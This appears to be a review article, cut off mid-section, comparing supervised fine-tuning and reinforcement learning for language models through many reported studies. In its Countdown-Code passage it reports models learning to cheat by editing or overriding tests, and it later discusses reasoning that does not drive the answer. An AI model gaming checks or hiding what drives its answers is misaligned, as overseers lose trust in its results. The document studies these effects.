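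Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, a weaker link than Shenfeld and colleagues had found. A straight line would therefore account for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. KL clearly separated RL from SFT but was poor at ranking SFT runs by how much they forgot. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own responses to knowledge questions produced a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while training it on expert responses produced a larger KL, 9.2, and a smaller drop, 11.9 points.

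### Interference between tasks

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) found negative examples useful in a different test. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, then merged the copies in pairs by combining their weight changes. They did not train the merged models further, so any drop in performance showed how much the changes for one task interfered with the other.

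With one common merging method, SFT models lost 19% of their average score and RL models lost 7.1%. On instruction following, the SFT score fell from 63.9 to 47.5, while the RL score stayed at 90.0. Logic puzzle scores fell for both, from 86.2 to 35.8 for SFT and from 85.2 to 64.6 for RL. Random weight changes of the same size did little harm, so the loss came from the particular changes that the other task required.

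Ren and colleagues attribute part of RL's edge over SFT to updates that shrink as the model succeeds more often. Under GRPO, if a share p of responses pass, the average size of an advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 when half the responses pass and about 0.2 when 99% do. SFT's updates also shrink as each token's probability approaches 1, although Ren and colleagues describe them as uniform. But RL's updates fade once the model's answers pass, whereas SFT's continue until the model predicts the expert's wording.

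The source of the data greatly affected how much the weights changed. In mathematics, the total change was 6.50 after SFT on a fixed dataset, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own filtered responses, and 0.78 after RL.

When Ren and colleagues left failed responses out of RL's updates, merging reduced the models' performance more than it did after full RL. Average accuracy before merging also fell, from 73.4 to 68.8. Negative examples may therefore reduce interference between merged models even if they have little effect on forgetting during a single training run. Merging models and measuring forgetting in a single run aren't equivalent tests, and the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the toy network.

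### Which strategies survive training?

Cheng and colleagues published a theorem in October 2026 that shows how even correct training examples can weaken other skills. In their model, the network chooses a strategy from a fixed list, and training on one problem changes its choice of strategy on another in proportion to how similarly it represents the two problems.

A strategy's score on a new problem is the sum of that problem's similarities to all the training problems on which the strategy works. As the KL penalty approaches zero, RL keeps only the highest-scoring strategies, in the proportions the starting model gave them. In SFT, a training problem counts toward a strategy's score only if the demonstration for that problem used the strategy.

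Suppose algebra and exhaustive search both work on every training problem, geometry works on none, and all the demonstrations use algebra. On a new problem that is similar to the training problems, the starting model chooses algebra 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. The chance of choosing the right strategy then depends on what the new problem needs:

| The new problem needs | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
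|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Search | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Geometry | 20% | 0% | 0% |

RL keeps search available because search works, even though no demonstration used it. SFT does better when the new problem needs the demonstrated strategy. Both methods lose geometry. The theorem assumes that the training problems don't influence one another and that the features the network uses never change. It also depends on similarities that are hard to measure in a real network, so it is easier to use for explaining results than for predicting them.

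In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, both methods caused forgetting. Besides training Qwen and Gemma with RL on mathematics, they trained other copies with SFT on 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. A selection of the scores, in percent, shows how much the outcome varied:

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma, before | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
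| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests outside mathematics after SFT and on 10 of them after RL, though usually by much less after RL. Qwen's fell on 10 after SFT and on 6 after RL. Some of these losses reflect changed habits rather than missing skills. In one tool-use example, Qwen after RL made the correct call but failed because it went on to simulate the rest of the interaction. The SFT models scored below chance on HaluEval, which asks for a yes or no, probably because they had stopped giving answers in the required form.

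GPQA-Diamond is the clearest exception to RL's advantage. Qwen scored 56.1% after SFT, ahead of both the RL model trained on mathematics and the one trained on mathematics and code, which scored 49.7%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen benefited from a teacher in its own model family, whose strategies were closer to its own. The comparison with Gemma doesn't isolate that cause, because Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not.

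### When SFT generalises

Other work has improved SFT's generalisation by changing the training data. In the card game, every training prompt stated the same rule. Yu and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues that varies the prompts to keep a model from relying on their surface wording. Yu and colleagues also cite several studies in which models trained without worked reasoning did much worse or generalised poorly.

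The difficulty of the training examples also affects generalisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that training vision-language models on hard examples significantly reduced their performance on unfamiliar data. Filtering the training set by difficulty made SFT generalise better than RL.

Comparisons between the two methods often give RL many more responses to learn from. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, RL sampled about 1.6 million responses (16 for each of 512 prompts at each of 200 steps), while SFT had 40,000 demonstrations. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that SFT generalised much better when it had as many correct responses as RL. A carefully mixed dataset also worked substantially better than responses from a larger model alone.

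Evaluating a model too early can also be misleading. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that during SFT on long reasoning, performance in other fields first fell, then recovered and improved with further training. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* reports the opposite trend, so longer training does not reliably fix the drop.

### What is method and what is data?

The best evidence that RL's advantage comes mainly from its data is that SFT does about as well when it uses that data. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with SFT on responses from an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained with SFT on responses collected during an RL run, and their model forgot only slightly more than with RL and learned slightly less.

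RL contributes by continuing to produce such data as the model changes and by making smaller updates once most answers pass. Developers who use SFT have to arrange this themselves, for example by sampling new responses before each training pass.

Staying close to the starting model is also a disadvantage when the teacher is much more capable than the student. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT on the larger model's solutions, but only 33.1% after RL on mathematics.

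## What should supervised fine-tuning prepare if reinforcement learning follows?

SFT can teach a model methods it would rarely find by itself, and RL can then make the successful ones more common. Developers who plan to use both usually start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the highest benchmark score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, note that separate teams often run the two stages, each improving its own score. Their experiments show that the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint is not always the best one to start RL from.

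### When a higher SFT score leads to a worse model

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. They scored each model by its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem. Some experiments varied how many examples SFT used and how often it repeated them, while others varied which examples it used.

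Eight passes over the same examples gave a better SFT score than two passes, but a visibly worse score after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but gave a significantly lower final score. SFT substantially improved Qwen3-4B-Base's score before RL but lowered its score after RL. In most experiments, though, two passes over half of the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

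For models based on Llama3-8B-Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Kang and colleagues found two better predictors: the SFT loss on expert solutions that were not in the training set, and pass@64. The table shows how closely the ranking from each measure agreed with the ranking after RL, where 1 means identical order:

| What varied in SFT | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
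|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't rank models trained on different datasets, because part of the loss then reflects how much each dataset differs from the held-out one. Among models trained on the same dataset, a rising loss was a sign that RL would add less. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any SFT model that has both lower accuracy and higher loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

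Their evidence covers only mathematics and GRPO. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on logic puzzles in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, varying the SFT loss instead of the data. In that test, pass@k at large k did not always predict the final ranking. One variant trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on expert tokens to which the model already assigned high probability. It had the highest accuracy before RL and the lowest after.

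### When the stronger SFT model stays ahead

Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that stronger SFT models were still stronger after RL. They built seven SFT datasets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. They then ran the same mathematics RL on two of these models and on a comparable model from DeepSeek. On AIME 2024, the better of their two models led the other by 6.6 points before RL and 1.6 points after. On AIME 2025, it also kept a substantial lead over the DeepSeek model.

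The two studies improved their SFT models in different ways. Liu and colleagues added new problems and more solutions to each problem, and in their regression, the new problems accounted for more of the improvement. The misleading gains in *Quagmires* came from repeating examples or choosing short ones. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral-NeMo more examples, its scores rose both before and after RL, consistent with the NVIDIA result. But three starting models are too few to establish a rule. Liu and colleagues also did not compare RL runs that started after different numbers of SFT passes.

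The benefit of starting from a strong SFT model also depended on the RL settings. After the second stage of RL on the strongest SFT model, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 64.6% at a sampling temperature of 0.6, 67.6% at 0.85 and 65.3% at 1.0. The 3-point difference between the first two settings is larger than the final gap between the two NVIDIA models. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a temperature that keeps the entropy of the model's token choices around 0.3.

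Intermediate scores can be poor predictors of later performance within RL too. The first RL stage limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. After the next stage, which allowed 16,000 tokens, the model reached 56.7%, while a model that had skipped the first stage reached 51.8%. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the short limit taught the model to reason concisely, which left room for harder problems later.

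### RL needs successes to reinforce

RL can strengthen a method only if the model sometimes uses it. If a model uses a method once in 10,000 responses, a group of eight responses has a 0.08% chance of including it. Raising the rate to one in ten through SFT increases that chance to 57%.

The same reasoning explains why pass@64 can be a better guide than accuracy. Imagine two SFT checkpoints. One always solves 60% of the training problems and never solves the others, while the other solves every problem half the time:

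| | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Groups of eight with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 60% of problems | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Solves every problem half the time | 50% | about 100% | 99% |

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures, so it can't improve the checkpoint with the higher accuracy. Real checkpoints lie between these extremes, but SFT that causes entropy collapse moves a model toward the one GRPO can't improve.

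*Select and Improve* tested whether including varied solution methods in the SFT data helps RL. Its problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by shuffled symbols so that the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, can't rely on familiar sums. Each problem includes a list of operations. Half of the problems give the starting number and ask for the result, and the other half give the result and ask for the starting number. Both kinds can be solved either by applying the operations in order or by undoing them from the end, but working forward is much easier when the start is known, and working backward is much easier when the result is known.

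The researchers trained one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. On problems with two to five operations, all three reached about 80% accuracy after SFT. RL then used either more problems of that length or longer ones. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations:

| Solutions used for SFT | After SFT | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
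|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Mixed | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

A developer choosing a model by its SFT score on long problems would have picked the forward-only model. After RL on long problems, that model solved 99% of the problems that asked for the result but only 11% of those that asked for the start. The mixed model initially chose between the methods at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, it learned to match the method to the problem, and it then kept getting better at executing each method.

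When *Select and Improve* used RL data in which 90% of the problems asked for the result, about the same share of responses worked forward. RL therefore didn't simply make one method dominant, but it also never produced a method that was missing from the SFT data. The task is artificial and the model is small, so this doesn't show that RL can't discover new methods elsewhere.

### Changing the SFT loss to suit RL

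*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the demonstrations but changes the target SFT trains toward. In ordinary SFT, the target at each position gives the expert's token a probability of 100%. *GIFT* uses a softer target, which it computes by multiplying the starting model's probability for the expert's token by exp(b), where b is a constant, and rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

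In the earlier example, the expert's answer began with "It". The model gave "It" a probability of 20% and "Paris" 70%. With b = 3, the new target is 83% for "It" and 15% for "Paris", so the one-word answer remains possible. This target is the optimal policy for KL-penalised RL on a single token, with a reward of 1 for the expert's choice and β = 1/b. Ordinary SFT is the limit as b goes to infinity.

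After the same RL training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.55% on six benchmarks when it had first been trained with GIFT, 4.49 points more than with ordinary SFT. Zhao and colleagues found that before RL, the model trained with ordinary SFT was slightly more accurate on a single attempt, but the one trained with GIFT improved more with additional attempts.

Zhang and colleagues propose PEAR, which changes how much each expert token counts. A teacher's solution may begin with a step that the student could take but continue in a way that the student almost never would. During RL, the student would take that first step and then get lost. PEAR therefore weights each token by how plausible the rest of the solution is for the student:

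weight of a token = product, over all later tokens, of (student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

Suppose two tokens follow the first step, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under the teacher and 0.3 and 0.2 under the student. The weight of the first step is (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.08, so SFT barely reinforces it. In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35 and slightly discount tokens that are far from the end. One unlikely token then has little effect, but a hundred in a row reduce the weight to less than 0.001.

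The PEAR experiments trained student models on about 100,000 correct responses from Qwen3-8B and then ran GRPO. In one test, RL used different logic puzzles from those in SFT. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy after RL was 38.3% with PEAR and 13.1% with ordinary SFT. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it was 61.7% with PEAR and 53.3% with ordinary SFT. In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 41% with PEAR, 36% with ordinary SFT, and 30% when each token's weight depended only on that token's own ratio. PEAR also beat DFT, in which a token's weight doesn't depend on the rest of the solution either.

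The largest gain in mathematics, from 14% to 39%, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With ordinary SFT, that model scored 1% on AIME 2024 after RL, so the gain partly reflects an unusually poor baseline. PEAR needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies with closed models may not provide, but substituting the probabilities of a related open model worked nearly as well.

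PEAR gives less weight to text that the student would not write, whereas *Select and Improve* found that SFT had to supply methods for RL to choose from. The two are compatible if the student can learn to carry out each new method reliably. But strong down-weighting could suppress a useful method before the student has learned it, and the accuracy results don't show how often this happens.

### Repairing mistakes and amplifying cheating

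If SFT mainly has to make successful responses possible, the demonstrations may not need to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this with OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They inserted realistic errors, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, into the expert solutions and carried each error through to the end. They varied the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the reasoning, the answer or both were wrong. Including an uncorrupted baseline, this gave 361 versions of the SFT data.

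After SFT alone, the chance of solving a problem within two attempts fell from 43.61% with clean data to an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupted. GRPO then raised the models to about 60%. Even the worst model that started from corrupted data finished only 1.83 points below the one that started from clean data. RL could repair the damage because the reference answers it used were correct and the base model could already solve about 22% of the problems on the first attempt.

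Misra and colleagues then replaced the solutions with three-line examples that showed only the required format. SFT on eight of these examples, each with a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to a score of 69.30% after RL. Clean GSM8K solutions led to 60.71%, and RL without SFT reached only 35.00%. They conclude that SFT supplies the form of a solution while RL finds reasoning that works. However, the answer checker accepted only one format, so SFT may have helped partly by teaching the model to use that format. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%, which suggests that results varied considerably between runs.

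Accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after RL across the 361 versions. However, accuracy after RL varied little between versions, which weakens the evidence that SFT accuracy is a poor predictor of it.

RL does not correct every fault a model learns during SFT. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could earn the reward by finding an expression that equalled the target, or by editing either file so that the test passed without a correct solution. The researchers could also check the arithmetic exactly, but did not use that check as a reward.

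OpenAI's o4-mini generated the demonstrations and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. As is common practice, only the responses that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 (fewer than 200) were cheats. After SFT on this data, the models' cheating rates were near zero, so a test at that point would have raised little concern. During RL, the rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose to 96.3%. The same model did not learn to cheat when it went through RL without the SFT stage.

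Models differed in how readily they learned to cheat. Two of the eight models that went straight to RL learned to cheat without demonstrations, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after SFT on the contaminated data. The demonstrations also affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overrode the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target number to one it could reach.

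The behaviour spread to HumanEval problems, where models cheated mainly by copying expected outputs from the visible tests into their code. Cheating accounted for 3% of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed those tests before training, and 38% after RL. Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

The reward explains why RL corrected the GSM8K errors but made the cheats more common. A response that copied a false sum into a wrong answer received no reward, so training suppressed it. Overriding the test received full reward, even when the model couldn't solve the puzzle. Filtering the demonstrations with the same test before SFT would not help, because any cheat that passes the test during RL would also pass it then.

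Khalifa and colleagues then used the exact arithmetic check to remove the cheats before SFT. Cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. Penalizing edits to the files during RL also reduced cheating and preserved honest performance. Telling the model not to edit the tests reduced cheating too, but the stricter version of that instruction lowered honest performance to zero.

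### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

The SFT loss covers every token of an expert's reasoning steps, but an outcome verifier checks only the final answer. After RL with such a verifier, a model can therefore still write out these steps even when they no longer contribute to its answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by interrupting models. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer it had given after its full reasoning. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

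CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_full)

Here p_full is the probability of that answer after all the reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. CIR is zero if the answer is equally likely wherever the reasoning stops. If the answer's probability stayed at 5% until the last token and then jumped to 95%, CIR would be about 0.49 with natural logarithms.

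They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also measured sufficiency, which is whether another language model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and question together. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks.

One explanation is that the model could learn many of these tasks without reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer immediately. The copy that reasoned was about 5 points less accurate than this one on tasks where both measures had ended low, but about 18 points more accurate on the other tasks.

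They then chose eight tasks on which CIR and sufficiency were both close to zero and ran SFT on reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini before RL. The SFT data left out the final answers, so it taught the model only how to work through a problem. Without SFT, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during RL. With 64 or 512 expert examples, it rose to about 0.4. Sufficiency ended below 0.1 without SFT and at about 0.75 with 512 examples. Accuracy was around 30% without SFT and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

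People who oversee a model by reading its reasoning need the answer to depend on that reasoning. If the answer is effectively fixed before the model starts writing, a reader can check every step and still not know why the model gave it. A harmful motive or a shortcut could have determined the answer without appearing in the text. High CIR doesn't rule this out, because a model can rely on its written steps and still omit other influences. But when CIR is near zero, readers can learn little from the text about how the model reached its answer.

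This gives developers a reason to care about the content of demonstrations even when RL can reach high accuracy without correct content. In the GSM8K experiment, demonstrations with false sums gave RL an excellent starting point for reaching high accuracy, but Misra and colleagues did not measure whether the model's final answers depended on its reasoning.

Developers can also reward the property directly. When Yu and colleagues added either CIR or sufficiency to the verifier reward, both measures generally improved, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the verifier alone. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so they also scored the responses after removing restatements of the question, and the improvement remained.

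## Is it better to train in sequence or to mix demonstrations and rewards?

In 2025, several research groups reported that training on demonstrations and rewards at the same time worked better than SFT followed by RL. In April 2026, researchers found that much of this advantage came from software bugs that had weakened the SFT models in the comparisons. The problem that the mixed methods address is still real, and on-policy distillation is another way to address it.

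### Why train on both at once?

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every response fails, so it can stall on hard problems. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. On the hard set, the reward collapsed to zero. One expert solution per problem would have given the model something to learn from.

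SFT has a different weakness. It trains a model to continue an expert's text, but in use the model has to continue its own. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how errors can then compound. If the model makes an early mistake that the expert never makes, it reaches a state that the demonstrations don't cover, and each later step can take it further from them.

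In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,000 questions by how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved them in eight attempts, then trained one copy of the model with SFT and another with RL. RL did better on questions the model had already solved at least three times, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. But SFT also made the model fail some questions it could previously answer.

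### One loss, two gradients

The simplest mixture adds the two objectives:

combined loss = −E[r(x, y)] − λ · log π(y\*|x)

Here y\* is the expert response, and the number λ sets the weight of the demonstration. With A(y) for the advantage of a response, each training step follows

(average over y from π of A(y) · ∇log π(y)) + λ · ∇log π(y\*)

Consider the first token of the answer about the capital of France. The model gives "It" a probability of 0.2 and "Paris" 0.7, and the expert wrote "It". Suppose that answers starting with either word are correct and all others are wrong. The table shows how hard each gradient pushes the raw scores up or down:

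| First token | Probability | RL push | SFT push | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.80 | +0.10 | +0.82 |
| Paris | 0.7 | +0.07 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| Any other | 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

The cross-entropy and reward gradients point in the same direction for "It" and for the wrong answers. They point in opposite directions for "Paris", which is correct but isn't what the expert wrote. The gradients for "Paris" cancel exactly at λ = 0.1, and at λ = 1 training makes "Paris" less likely even though the model had favored it.

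When a model's responses to a problem all fail or all pass, RL contributes nothing to the update, so the demonstration determines all of it. This is useful on problems the model can't solve, but on problems it always solves, the demonstration only teaches the expert's wording. When Yan and colleagues added an SFT loss to RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model averaged 40.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, below both RL alone (45.5) and SFT alone (44.1).

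### How the mixed methods work

The main mixed methods use different rules for when a demonstration counts. In LUFFY, Yan and colleagues add an expert solution by DeepSeek-R1 to seven of the model's own responses to form a GRPO group of eight. They compute the advantage as the reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's responses fail, the average is 0.125, so the expert solution has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If all seven pass, every advantage is zero and the model does not imitate the expert solution.

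The expert solution comes from a different policy, and the usual correction is to multiply each token's update by the model's probability for that token divided by the expert's. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1 to avoid having to compute it. For an advantage of 1, a token with probability p then receives a push of p(1 − p), the same as in DFT, and the model nearly ignores expert tokens that it finds unlikely. In their tests, this version improved quickly at first, but its entropy collapsed and its scores levelled off near those of ordinary RL. LUFFY therefore replaces p in the objective with p/(p + 0.1), which shifts the emphasis to less likely tokens:

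| Probability of the expert's token | SFT push | Push without the change | LUFFY push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

ReLIFT, from Ma and colleagues, keeps GRPO and SFT updates separate. It runs GRPO and collects the questions on which every response fails. It gets a solution to each from a stronger model or a person, checks the final answer, and stores the solution. When there are enough solutions for a batch, it takes one SFT step on them, with an extra loss term that discourages low entropy. SFT steps are frequent early in training and become rarer as the model improves. The run used only 8,640 demonstrations.

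SRFT, from Fu and colleagues, applies the SFT and RL losses in a single stage and uses the model's entropy to set their weights. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and has it write the rest. Jiang and colleagues describe it as applying an SFT loss to the expert's part and an RL loss to the model's continuation. HPT uses SFT on prompts where the model's success rate is below a threshold and RL on prompts where it is above.

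The published results favoured mixing demonstrations and rewards. LUFFY, which mixes the two, averaged 50.1 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for SFT followed by RL, and used 59% as many GPU hours. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it scored 57.8, compared with 44.8 for SFT followed by RL.

### Two bugs in the baselines

The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A large batch of examples often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before changing the weights. To save more memory, developers can move part of this work to the computer's main processor. In this setting, according to Alexis Limozin's correction, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the software copied only the first micro-batch's gradient and dropped the rest. With eight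 micro-batches, seven-eighths of the examples had no effect on the update, but training continued without an error message.

The second bug was in how OpenRLHF, a program built on DeepSpeed, averaged the SFT loss. Each GPU averaged the loss over its own tokens, and OpenRLHF then averaged those results. If one GPU had 1,000 response tokens and another had 4,000, each token on the first counted four times as much as each token on the second. The corrected version divides by the total number of tokens on all GPUs. The first bug, in DeepSpeed itself, caused most of the drop in performance.

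LUFFY's SFT baselines came from OpenRLHF, and Prefix-RFT reused them. ReLIFT used another program that relies on DeepSpeed, but its exact settings have not been released. SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. HPT does not describe its SFT settings in detail, so it is unclear whether the bugs affected its baseline.

The team that found the bugs retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 demonstrations with working software and then ran RL:

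| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, the best mixed method in mathematics | 53.2 | 62.5 |

Corrected SFT alone scored higher in mathematics than LUFFY's published average. Outside mathematics, SRFT still led the sequence by 2.6 points. The 50-step version also needed less computation than the mixed methods, about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

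The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks and SFT alone 33.9, while HPT, the best mixed method, averaged 21.5. The team measured LUFFY and ReLIFT itself but took the Llama scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT from those methods' papers, which used a different prompt format. The 22.2-point lead over HPT is therefore the difference between a new measurement and a published one. The lead over ReLIFT, the better of the two mixed methods the team measured, was 28.1 points.

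Training rewards suggest why the order matters. After SFT, Llama began RL with about 60% of its responses passing, so most groups could contain both successes and failures. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, the pass rate never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. The model had to learn to solve the problems while RL was already running, so RL had few successes to reinforce.

These experiments cover two models and use only mathematics for training. They do not show whether a mixed method would help a model that has already had proper SFT.

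### A larger SFT stage

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion and tested that remaining question in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. When training started from a Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint that SFT no longer improved, ordinary RL did better than the mixed methods, and SRFT failed to converge stably.

Ding and colleagues also compared complete training routes. SFT peaked at 76.9 points, and RL after SFT reached 78.1. With unlimited training, the mixed method LUFFY was projected to reach at most 72.7, and RL alone 74.3. The routes used different amounts of data. SFT had up to 889,000 demonstrations, while the mixed methods had about 37,000 problems because they had converged poorly on the larger set.

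Results for Llama-3.2-3B make it harder to attribute the whole gap to data. LUFFY scored 8.5 points and HPT 12.2, while SFT on only 1,000 carefully chosen solutions scored 24.2. SFT on the full dataset scored 67.7, and RL then added 1 to 3 points, depending on the version of the algorithm, so most of the sequence's advantage here came from SFT.

The results also depend on the starting model. HPT did better than the other RL-based methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematics in its pretraining, but worse than plain GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. A method tested only on the mathematics model could therefore look more useful than it is.

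### When the gains don't add up

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, tried five ways of combining SFT and RL in models that process images as well as text: SFT followed by RL, alternating the two, shifting gradually from one to the other, mixing the training data, and merging separately trained models. None combined the full gains of both methods, so training in sequence and mixing may both fall short for these models.

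SFT on long reasoning helped with hard questions but made answers wordier and lowered accuracy on easy ones. RL shortened answers and improved accuracy at every level of difficulty, though it helped less than SFT on the hardest questions. Each combination of the two traded some of one method's benefits for the other's. A model that has learned to reason at length about everything will also give long answers to easy questions unless it learns to tell them from hard ones.

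### Letting a teacher grade the student's own text

On-policy distillation takes its responses from the model in training, as RL does, and gets feedback on every token, as SFT does. The student model writes a response. A stronger teacher model reads it and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The student then minimises

average over y from π of Σₜ [ log π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_T(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

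π is the student and π_T is the teacher. The tokens' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response, so this quantity is KL(π ‖ π_T), the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. In practice, Thinking Machines uses the negative of the bracketed term as each token's advantage and ignores the token's effect on later tokens. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.7, the advantage is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.07 and +0.25 when the teacher gives it 0.9.

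In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong because it didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. A pass/fail reward can't show where the reasoning went wrong.

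The objective is also a special case of KL-penalised RL, as *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) shows. Give each response the reward log(π_T(y)/π₀(y)) and set β to 1. The objective becomes

E[log π_T(y) − log π₀(y)] − E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)] = −KL(π ‖ π_T)

The reference model π₀ cancels unless developers multiply the reward by a factor other than 1. A factor above 1 moves the optimum past the teacher. Suppose the reference model uses a good method 50% of the time and the teacher uses it 80% of the time. The teacher's odds of using it are four times the reference model's, so doubling the reward makes the optimal student's odds 16 times the reference model's, and the student uses the method 94% of the time. Doubling the reward would also exaggerate any bad habit that the teacher shows more often than the reference model.

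### What distillation costs and achieves

Thinking Machines quotes results from the developers of Qwen3, who compared two ways of continuing from the same SFT model:

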